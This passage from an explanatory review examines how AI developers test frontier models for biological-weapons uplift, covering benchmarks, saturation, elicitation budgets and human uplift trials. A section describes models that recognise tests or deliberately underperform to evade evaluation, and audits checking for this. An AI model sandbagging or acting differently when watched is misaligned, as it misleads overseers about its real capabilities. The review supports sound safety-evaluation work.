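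ABC-Bench supports the fairly specific conclusion that a model can complete certain steps at least as well as an individual expert. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the three tasks don't cover the whole path to harm.

### Simulated laboratory work

A longer simulation can test whether a model keeps a project on course. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one that Sequitur Research ran on GPT-6.2 Astra. The model had to plan changes to the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate simulated instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the results. The tasks represented several weeks of laboratory work. Nobody guided the model once a run had started, and the test measured how much of the work it could complete.

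Unlike separate questions, such a test captures how an early mistake can ruin everything that follows. But a simulation includes only the problems its designers thought of and knew how to model. A human baseline is also harder to obtain than for a question set, since a scientist would have to work through a project of the same length. OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a threshold for which results would indicate a concerning level of uplift. Without one, a high score can show that models are improving at laboratory planning, but not that this model has become dangerous.

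### Why a low score tells evaluators more than a high one

A model that lacks a skill can't help with the parts of a harmful project that require it, so a low score is evidence against the capability. A high score removes that evidence, but it doesn't show that the model can help with the rest of the project. Ho and Berg likewise regard poor results on biology benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, as a good sign and strong results as highly ambiguous.

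A model's failure on a test can change an evaluator's estimate much more than a pass, as an invented example shows. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model could seriously help a novice. Suppose also that a model that could help would pass a troubleshooting test 95 per cent of the time, and one that couldn't would pass 70 per cent of the time because the test covers only part of the work. The chance that the model could help then falls to about 14 per cent if it fails, but rises to only about 58 per cent if it passes.

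A low score is reassuring only if the people in the threat model need the tested skill and can't get it elsewhere. Failing VCT would be evidence that a model can't help a lone science graduate much with virology, but it would matter much less for a weapons programme that employs virologists. A low score would also mean little if refusals, missing tools or a small test budget had lowered it.

### Saturation

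A test is saturated when models score so highly that it no longer separates them. In the example above, suppose that models improve until they pass 95 per cent of the time, whether or not they could help a novice. The evaluator's estimate then stays at 50 per cent after either a pass or a fail.

Ho and Berg found in June 2025 that models had gone from mostly below the expert baselines on biology tests in early 2023 to clearly above them, and that they scored close to the maximum on most public tests. VCT was the exception among the three sets that developers used most. The near-maximum scores mattered because question sets made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

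OpenAI's verdicts changed over the same period. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o "Low" for biological threats after testing how much the model improved experts' and novices' answers to relevant questions. A year later, it said its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known threats. It reported four biology tests for its o3 model. On one, it observed that scores were approaching saturation, and on the other three o3 matched or outperformed the experts. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* of July 2025 reported that OpenAI had decided to treat the new product as "High" in biology and chemistry.

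Anthropic had a similar problem with LAB-Bench. When it released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said it considered its version of the test saturated and no longer valid for ruling out dangerous capabilities. But it later reported that the Claude 4 models were below the threshold on the test, without repeating the warning. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) criticizes this inconsistency, among other things.

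No model has reached the maximum score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), and the test still distinguishes newer models from older ones. But developers can no longer use it to argue that a leading model knows less than a virologist, so it no longer supports a verdict of "low" for those models.

Saturated tests can still provide reassurance about a small model that does badly on them, and an unexpected fall in a large model's score can reveal a problem with the test or the model. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model aimed at life scientists, still lists older question types, including ProtocolQA and a virology troubleshooting test, alongside newer tests in which the model predicts biological results.

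### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) separates the biology tests for its High threshold from those for its Critical threshold and from others included for information. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that results had slipped slightly on the High tests and improved slightly on the Critical ones. The model was still over the High threshold despite the decline, so the remaining question was whether it had reached Critical. Mowshowitz doubted that it had, but was not confident, partly because models may deliberately underperform in tests.

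Several of the tests measure research ability more than factual knowledge. In EUREKA-Bench, the model develops a new method for making predictions in computational biology. OpenAI measures how accurately the method predicts results the model hasn't seen, and grades the method's originality separately. OpenAI reasons that scientific creativity could lead to dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate, but the same creativity could just as easily lead to new medicines.

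In Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that the results will support a given hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics for this test. That is so few that, if each result tested one hypothesis, someone tossing a coin would get at least two-thirds right about one time in ten. OpenAI describes Bio-Probe, EUREKA-Bench and the laboratory simulation as exploratory, which seems right given how little anyone knows about how their scores relate to actual harm.

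OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to look for sensitive information and new ideas for biological threats, using a version of the model without safeguards. The experts concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". This is useful evidence about scientific creativity, which question sets measure poorly. But the experts were told to use minimal, open-ended prompts, like an attacker without specialist knowledge who was just starting to look for ideas. The result is therefore less reassuring about a skilled team that knows what to ask, and such a team is the most likely kind of user to attempt a novel weapon.

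### Criticisms of the reports

In 2025, Stein-Perlman complained mainly that companies published strong results and then called their models safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. OpenAI did not explain why o3 fell short of the High threshold when it had done as well as experts. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet consistently get people through the main bottlenecks, but it published results from only six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, although a less capable model can still be dangerous.

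Some thresholds were hard to make sense of. Ho and Berg point out that in Anthropic's weapons-planning trial, the threshold for "significant additional risk" was five times the internet group's 25 per cent, or 125 per cent, which no result could have reached if the maximum was 100 per cent.

One reader replied to Stein-Perlman that very high thresholds are defensible because real projects require long-term memory and continual learning, which the tests don't measure. This is a good reason to doubt that a high score proves danger, but it doesn't show that the model is safe, which is what the companies were claiming. Companies also have a legitimate reason for secrecy, since detailed results could help an attacker. Ho and Berg partly accept this but see little danger in publishing the range of possible scores or how much effort testers put into getting good answers.

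*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with a reporting standard called STREAM, and also called for greater transparency. OpenAI has since met part of the criticism by separating the High tests from the Critical ones, which lets readers see which results are relevant to which verdict. But the laboratory simulation has no stated threshold, so Stein-Perlman's central request, that companies say what result would change their minds, still applies to some of the newest tests.

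### Shortcuts and contamination

A model can answer a question correctly without using the skill being tested. It may have seen the question during training (contamination), or it may pick up on a clue in the wording, such as the correct option tending to be the longest. Both problems raise scores, so they make a high score weaker evidence of real ability. They don't make a low score any less reassuring, because a model that fails despite such help probably lacks the skill.

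Newer tests have dealt with much of this. SecureBio revised VCT to make it more resistant to shortcuts, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 per cent on both versions, so the removed shortcuts probably contributed little to its score. Bio-Probe uses results that the academics had not yet shared publicly, so a model is very unlikely to have memorised them. ABC-Bench requires the model to produce a working design or program instead of choosing between options. However, any test that developers use repeatedly may influence how they train later models, so a test may not stay fair even if its questions are private.

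### The distance between a score and a risk

The hardest criticism to answer is that all these tests leave out the physical world. Ho and Berg describe two versions of it. One is that laboratory work depends on hands-on skills that people can't learn from text. The other is that a weapon-maker needs equipment and facilities that are expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention.

Ho and Berg think that both objections have some force but that sceptics may overstate them. Expert virologists don't seem to regard manual skill as a much larger obstacle than the others, and many people already have access to suitable laboratories. Ho and Berg conclude that the 2025 tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but made it plausible enough that nobody could rule it out. They therefore consider Anthropic largely justified in adding safeguards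 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

Later tests have come somewhat closer to real laboratory work. The robot experiments with o4-mini-high showed that a model's instructions could work on real DNA, at least for one routine procedure with good equipment. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 everyday laboratory tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that older tests relied on charts and images selected for scientific papers and could miss the ambiguity of failed experiments and conflicting observations. BioBasicsBench answers the complaint about tidy questions, but it doesn't test manual skill. Sequitur's simulation assumes an advanced and well-resourced facility, so it doesn't test access to equipment, which is one of the main obstacles for a small group with little money.

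Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, focused his review, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), on the gap between benchmark scores and real-world risk. A score of 61 per cent on VCT is the share of questions a model answered correctly. Calculating a risk from it would require estimates of attackers, success rates and casualties, as Google DeepMind's threshold for expected harm does. VCT provides none of these estimates, and harder questions would not provide them either.

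Batalis argues that this is no reason to dismiss the tests, since a well-designed experiment can answer the question it was designed for even if it leaves others open. Claims about the results should cover only what evaluators measured. Chan and colleagues recommend measuring information finding, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately, with results for users at different levels of expertise. Their review found much clearer evidence that AI helps with digital tasks than with physical ones. If that is right, a developer cannot use a model's score on computer-based design to estimate how much the model would help a novice at a laboratory bench.

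## Making sure the test reaches the model's full ability

A low score is reassuring only if the testers gave the model what it needed to succeed, because a user who later supplies more computing time or better tools may get much better results. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that a capability claim describes only a testing configuration if it does not explain how testers elicited the capability.

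When Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test so that newer models could use their settings for longer reasoning, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Their order reversed although neither model had changed. Anthropic doesn't consider differences this small meaningful, but elicitation can have much larger effects. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research in which better elicitation improved models as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

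### Why tests underestimate models

Developers usually deal with refusals by testing a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Anthropic used one for several of its biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, but it was a snapshot from earlier in training, so the tests may still have underestimated the released model. The helpful-only version occasionally refused or did badly on a small fraction of tasks. Anthropic also suspects that its scientific reasoning was somewhat worse than the released model's, which modestly reduced the company's confidence in its findings. Developers also have to keep a helpful-only version secure, because it would help anyone with access to it carry out harmful requests.

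Testing the release candidate itself avoids the problem of early snapshots, but the tests can't start until training is nearly finished, which may delay the release. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers test a nearby snapshot and use automated measures to check that later training hasn't changed the model much, but these techniques are not yet reliable. Late changes can affect what a model is able to do. AISI tested two snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks from start to finish (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*).

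Models also do worse without the tools that a real user would have, such as a command line, a programming environment or internet access. Evaluators can run the same task with different tools to see how much each one adds. Anthropic did this in a test where models predicted whether modified versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly. It tried five combinations of tools and training data, with eight attempts at each and up to 24 hours per attempt, for a total of up to 960 hours of processor time per model. These tests cover only tools that exist now. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model that fails today may pass with tools released later, or when combined with another model that has different strengths.

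Weak prompting is harder to rule out, because there is always another prompt to try. Testers can ask the model to break a task into steps, generate several answers and choose the best, or have several copies criticise each other's work. AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and says current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, so the main requirement is skilled staff time for each new test. Anthropic found that better prompting and software reduced some of Mythos 5.1's faults in biology, but gaps in ideas and knowledge remained despite persistent effort. Those gaps are stronger evidence of a real limit than a single failed attempt would be, but they are not conclusive, because Anthropic also says that even experienced researchers find it hard to get the most scientific help out of a model.

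A model may also have had too little training on the particular task. Developers can address this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on the capability being tested. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that commits to using fine-tuning, optimised prompts and whatever tools maximise performance, and to matching the resources of the actors in its threat model. The paper scored this commitment at 75 per cent because the developer didn't say what resources it assumed those actors had or how much computing it would spend on fine-tuning. Fine-tuning in a hazardous field requires expert training data, and if it works, the developer has made a model more dangerous than the one it plans to release.

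The remaining source of underestimation is too little computing time. Evaluators usually set the limit in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. They can raise the limit in steps and plot the score at each one, though this multiplies the number of runs they have to pay for.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos 5.1

In one test related to CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, Mythos 5.1 received a set of RNA sequences with scores from an undisclosed measurement. It had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score as high as possible. Since 2018, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology, telling them to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts, each with two hours of tool use, a graphics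 processor and one million tokens.

The model's predictions beat the 90th percentile of the human participants, and its designs beat the 75th. In one attempt, it predicted the scores better than any participant had. Anthropic concluded that the model matched the top performers in the US labour market on this kind of task.

A group of outside reviewers agreed that the model probably hadn't reached CB-2, but thought it might have done better with a larger budget. They pointed out that a million tokens cost $50, while Anthropic pays scientists in this field the equivalent of $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. Two to three hours at those wages comes to $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times $50. The reviewers' lower range may allow for the graphics processor or for people who finished early. Equal spending would have given the model 6 to 15 million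 tokens, or about 7.5 to 19 million at the $40 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for the model's successor, *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The comparison also depends on how Anthropic counted tokens. Text a model reads is much cheaper than text it writes, at $8 per million tokens for Mythos 5.2 compared with $40. If the allowance covered both, the model's million tokens probably cost less than $50, and the gap was wider than the reviewers thought.

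Giving a model and a person equal budgets is a fair way to compare their skill, but it is the wrong standard for safety. The team Anthropic describes in CB-2 might have millions of dollars, and it would have no reason to limit its spending to the cost of three hours of a scientist's time. It could also pay for many attempts and keep the best one, if it could identify it.

Anthropic ran a version of the test with a larger budget, which the reviewers didn't mention. Mythos 5.1 had 24 hours of tool use, two million tokens and eight scored reports from attempts by an earlier model. It improved on every measure, so the original test had not reached the model's limit. But Anthropic changed the time, tokens and reports all at once, so the result doesn't show which of them helped.

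To settle the budget question, Anthropic could repeat the original test without the reports, at budgets of perhaps one, two, four and eight million tokens, with enough time at each. If the average prediction scores were 0.70, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.71, the original limit would have made almost no difference, and the reviewers' objection would fail for this set of tools and prompts. If the scores were 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, the reviewers would be right that the published score was only a lower bound. More generally, METR (2026) says that a score at one fixed level of spending is enough if performance levels off early, but less useful if performance is still rising at high levels of spending.

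Neither curve would determine whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed CB-2, because the model already matched leading specialists on this task. Anthropic based its verdict mainly on human experts' assessments of the model's weaknesses in original ideas and strategic judgement, so the verdict depends more on whether those experts elicited the model's full ability.

### How much larger budgets add

The clearest measurements of how the token budget affects results come from cybersecurity. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI reported that about 8 per cent of its tasks were solved only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80 per cent of the time on cyber tasks that would take a skilled person roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens,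 they succeed at the same rate on tasks that would take roughly 14 hours.

Gains in other fields vary much more. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than most published tests allow and let them submit more than one answer. The table shows the average gain from using the larger token budget instead of the usual one.

| Test | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
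|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

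The gains on the two software tests are small partly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on them by about 25 per cent. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the set had only 12 problems and the gain differed widely between models. HealthBench is the real exception, since even a budget hundreds of times larger made almost no difference. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent.

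Repeated submissions raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam by 9.3 points when models received no information about their answers, and by 25.2 points when they learned whether each answer was right. Most users have no answer key, so the larger figure may overstate what they could achieve.

None of these tests covers the biology most relevant to weapons. If AISI's explanation is right, a larger budget should help more with a computer-based design task that has a measurable score than with advice about a failed experiment, which can only be checked in the laboratory. But this is an analogy, and developers would have to measure the effect on their own biology tests. They would also have to repeat the measurement for new models, because newer models generally gain more from large budgets, and a limit that made no difference to an older model's results may hide a good deal of a newer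 model's ability.

### How large a safety margin to leave

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. It also found that the success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled, which would be about 5.4 percentage points in this example. If a developer had set its threshold at 20 per cent, the model would score well below it at 2 million tokens and cross it at about 14 million.

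A developer that tested only at 2 million tokens would therefore need a margin of 25 points to cover an attacker who used 50 million. The attacker would need little money, since AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing at the larger budget would be better than guessing the margin, though it would cost the developer more than it costs the attacker, because a reliable estimate requires many tasks and several attempts at each.

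The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI on these tests, suggests using cost per success to choose a budget. This is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It tends to fall at first as the budget grows, then rises once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that would fail anyway. The budget where it is lowest is a sensible limit for someone buying useful work, but may be too low for a safety test, because an attacker who needs only one success might keep paying well beyond that point. Results at small budgets still matter for a different threat model, since they show what someone with little money could do.

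Even a test at a very large budget can't include techniques that nobody has invented yet. The Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving a margin for them, or treating the result as valid only for a limited time. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes a similar approach in another field, where the question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, allowing for modest improvements in tools and supporting software. Three months may be reasonable for a company that can test again and withdraw its model, but it is far too short for open weights, which people can keep improving for years.

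A large margin may also place harmless models under restrictions. In AISI's example, a margin of 25 points would lead a developer to treat a model that can reach only 5 per cent at any budget the same as one that can reach 30 per cent. In the 2026 talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposes that safety frameworks account for realistic high-compute use. That seems the right standard, provided the developer says whose use it considers realistic.

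### Test recognition and deliberate underperformance

All these remedies depend on the model trying to do well. A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would with a real user, so its score may not predict its behaviour in real use. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 mentioned the possibility of being tested about as often as earlier models did. But when researchers examined the internal activity of an early snapshot, they found cases where it had apparently recognised a test without mentioning it, so counting these mentions will miss some cases of recognition.

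Models can also underperform on purpose. AISI found that they can sometimes do this when prompted to, according to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of AISI's report by the law firm CMS. To check whether Mythos 5.1 had done so unprompted, Anthropic had another model grade 500 transcripts from its tests on known biological weapons and 300 from its cyber tests. None scored above 1 out of 10 for signs of deliberate underperformance. This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic calls the audit lightweight, and it could only find signs visible in the transcripts.

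*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper, concludes that tests of behaviour show the least a model can do, but show the most it can do only if the model cooperates. If so, a developer that uses only such tests to rule out a capability is assuming that the model cooperated. That assumption may well be correct for current models, but a low score can't confirm it.

### What a report should disclose

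Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should require developers to state and defend assumptions of this kind, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate. AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, steps, time and money, and McFadyen and colleagues ask for scores across a range of budgets. To judge whether a model had a fair chance, a reader needs to know:

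- which version the developer tested, how close it was to release, and how often it refused
- how many tokens, hours and dollars each attempt could use, and whether the token count includes text the model read
- how many attempts the model made, and whether the score is the average or the best
- which tools it had, which ones testers withheld (for privacy, for example), and whether it learned if its answers were right
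- how much staff time, data and computing went into prompts and fine-tuning
- how the score changed with the budget, and whether it was still rising at the end
- how the developer checked for deliberate underperformance
- whose resources the testers were trying to match, and when they plan to test again

Anthropic's account of the RNA test includes the model version, time limit, tools and number of attempts, which is more than many reports provide. It omits how the company counted tokens and how the score changed when only the budget varied. The dispute with the reviewers can't be resolved without that information.

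## Human trials of how much a model helps

Even a thorough capability test shows only what a model does when skilled testers operate it, but most thresholds in company policies concern what a person can do with the model's help. Researchers measure this in human uplift trials, which compare people who have the model with similar people who don't. These trials are slow and expensive.

### How a controlled trial works

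Researchers first decide who may take part. For a trial about novices, they exclude people who already have the relevant skills, and sometimes people who know too little to act on good advice. They then randomly assign participants to groups with or without the model. If volunteers chose their own group, the keenest AI users would probably choose the model, and researchers couldn't tell whether the model or the users' enthusiasm had helped. If the groups are large enough, random assignment makes them similar in talent and patience.

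The control group works with the baseline tools, usually the internet without AI. Graders should not know which group produced the work, because a grader who expects the model to help may mark its users more generously. Participants will know whether they have the model, so their expectations of it may still affect how hard they try.

Before seeing any results, researchers choose an outcome, such as completing a procedure, and a rule for deciding whether a difference matters. The rule is usually statistical significance. A difference is significant at the 5 per cent level if, when the model has no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. In a very large trial, even a trivial difference can be significant, so a good rule also sets a minimum size.

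In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state which results would rule a capability in or out, what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, and whether they registered those conditions in advance. They wrote this standard mainly for question sets, but the same disclosures matter even more for a human trial, because it is expensive to repeat one with better criteria.

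### Early and small trials

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early trials before presenting a much larger one. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. In a study published in 2024, RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64, meaning that if the model had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large 64 per cent of the time). But 15 teams are too few to detect anything except a very large effect, and the models dated from the summer of 2023.

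OpenAI's trial of the same year had 50 experts and 50 students, some of whom used GPT-4 as well as the internet. It found at most mild uplift, which was not statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. Researchers who test 20 outcomes at the 5 per cent level should expect about one false alarm, so they often divide the 5 per cent by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). This makes false alarms less likely but also makes a real effect harder to detect.

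Anthropic ran a trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts in 2024 and a laboratory trial with eight people in 2025, and neither showed uplift. In a planning trial, Claude Opus 4 users scored 2.53 times as much as the internet-only group, but each group had only eight to ten people. One unusually good plan could noticeably move the average of a group that small, so the trial doesn't reliably show that the true ratio is below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8.

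Some developers still run small trials. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI gave ten novices its open-weight model Beam and ten others Kimi K3, a more capable open-weight model. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but the median was zero in both groups, so a minority of the Kimi users accounted for the gap. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gave material uplift. Comparing two models can show that one helps less than the other, but not how much either helps beyond internet search.

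### Novices in a real laboratory

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial so far, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial's 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the main laboratory methods. Participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled parts of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless gene-therapy virus. They had safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody told them how to do the tasks.

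An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone, using a public source of random numbers so that others could check the assignment. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off. Firewalls blocked the internet group from all known AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. Four members of that group later reported using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

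Among the staff, only two coordinators knew who was in which group, and they mixed the samples before passing them on for assessment. Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold for success on one task after the trial had ended, but they did so before learning who had used AI, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour either group.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI managed this (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, known as the risk ratio, was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This interval is wide, and any effect within it is reasonably compatible with the data, so AI might have cut novices' chances by three quarters or multiplied them by more than two and a half.

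The AI group seemed to make more partial progress. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (79.7 against 62.5 per cent). The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

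They then combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (A credible interval contains the true value with 95 per cent probability, if the statistical model is right.) The consistent lead across steps makes a modest benefit likely, but an unplanned analysis is weaker evidence than the main outcome would have been if more people had succeeded.

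In an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, by contrast, more people succeeded with AI than without it (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day procedure on harmless bacteria, five with OpenAI's o1 model and the internet and five with the internet alone. On the first attempt, three people succeeded with the model and one without it. If the model had made no difference, a random split would still have put at least three of the four successful people in the AI group about one time in four.

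Romero-Severson and colleagues report that, after a second attempt, four out of five had succeeded in one group and three out of five in the other. However, they describe only two successes in the internet group, one at the first attempt and one at the second. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which would tend to hide a difference between the groups.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that studies like theirs should not aim for statistical significance, because people vary too much and samples will always be small. They recommend recording in detail where people get stuck and how they use the model. In their preparations, they noticed that a version of ChatGPT with audio and video kept giving volunteers instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Such observations help explain a result, but a company that has to say whether a model "significantly" helps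 novices also needs to estimate how much it helps, which it can't do from detailed notes on ten people.

### Novices at a computer

Trials of computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, including VCT and ABC-Bench, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months. They alternated between having AI and only the internet, which accounted for differences in their ability. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, did programming tasks, usually one each, with or without AI.

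Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a 4.16-fold improvement (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that is an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure. The success rate rose about three and a half times. The whole interval is far above 1, so chance is not a plausible explanation. However, all the written answers came from the same ten people, who may not be typical of novices.

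On VCT, novices scored 5.1 per cent with the internet and 27.7 per cent with AI, compared with 22.2 per cent for virologists. The virologists had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did relative to them. On most of the tests, the best model alone outscored the novices with AI. On a molecular biology test, for instance, novices with AI scored 25.3 per cent and a model alone scored 49.2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants sometimes trusted the models too little, since those who deferred to the models more scored higher.

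AI gave no advantage on one of the eight sets, a virology design task where the internet group scored 58.2 per cent and the AI group 53.4 per cent. Zhang and colleagues had given participants the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result hard to interpret. Still, the result suggests that some of the uplift on other tasks came from finding information, and that giving the control group a good reading list would have narrowed the gap.

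The models in this trial had their ordinary safeguards, but 89.6 per cent of the people using them gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them. Some may have had trouble without mentioning it, so this is weaker evidence than answers to a direct question would have been.

### Why results on screen and at the bench differ

Both novice trials used many of the same models, so a difference in the models is unlikely to explain why only one trial found a large effect. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices lack the knowledge to ask useful questions or recognise a wrong answer, a problem that expert-written test questions hide. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the models to examine, and people who used the models more were no more successful at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the AI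 group lost some confidence in the models, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

A similar gap can appear in tasks that involve no manual work. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised study of medical advice, found that models working alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5 per cent of cases, no better than the control group. These participants only had to describe symptoms and read replies, so much of the models' knowledge must have been lost in the conversation.

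The usual explanation for novices' failure at the bench is that they lack tacit knowledge. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans tested this explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by going through the transcripts and notebooks from the Active Site trial. They looked at the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting any hands-on work. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the correct materials but only 12 of them (21 per cent) completed the task, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle.

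Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of those 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. By their count, only 29 people had the right materials and method in their final attempt, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded. They conclude that bad advice from the models partly caused the failures, and report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 41 per cent figure may be too high for novices in general, because people who made the right choices may also have been more careful at the bench.

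If novices are held back by a lack of manual skill, better models may change little, but if bad advice holds them back, uplift should grow as the advice improves. SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak warn in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* against relying on inexperience for security. The laboratory trial gives them some support, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher or AI, although experts had expected this task to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. But completion rates on the other core tasks were low, so inexperience is still a considerable obstacle.

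Researchers know little about how to translate results from one kind of study into another. Chan and colleagues advise against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory studies. In October 2026, the UVA School of Data Science announced a $3.4 million grant to Stephen Turner and his colleagues for research on how well benchmark scores track ability in a real laboratory (*Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*).

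### Amazon's threshold exceedance criteria

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon and the rest at the consultancy Nemesys Insights, tried to turn the vague wording of company thresholds into conditions a trial can check. Their threshold exceedance criteria specify who counts as a non-expert, which weapons and stages of a project a trial must cover, and how much better people must do with the model. They applied the criteria in all four weapon domains to a frontier model before its release.

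Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered and 527 produced usable plans. In three domains, participants needed at least one relevant university-level course but could not have finished a degree in the subject. In the nuclear domain, they needed no courses and could have taken at most two. The researchers excluded complete beginners because beginners could hardly act on the model's advice, and people with more training because they might not need it.

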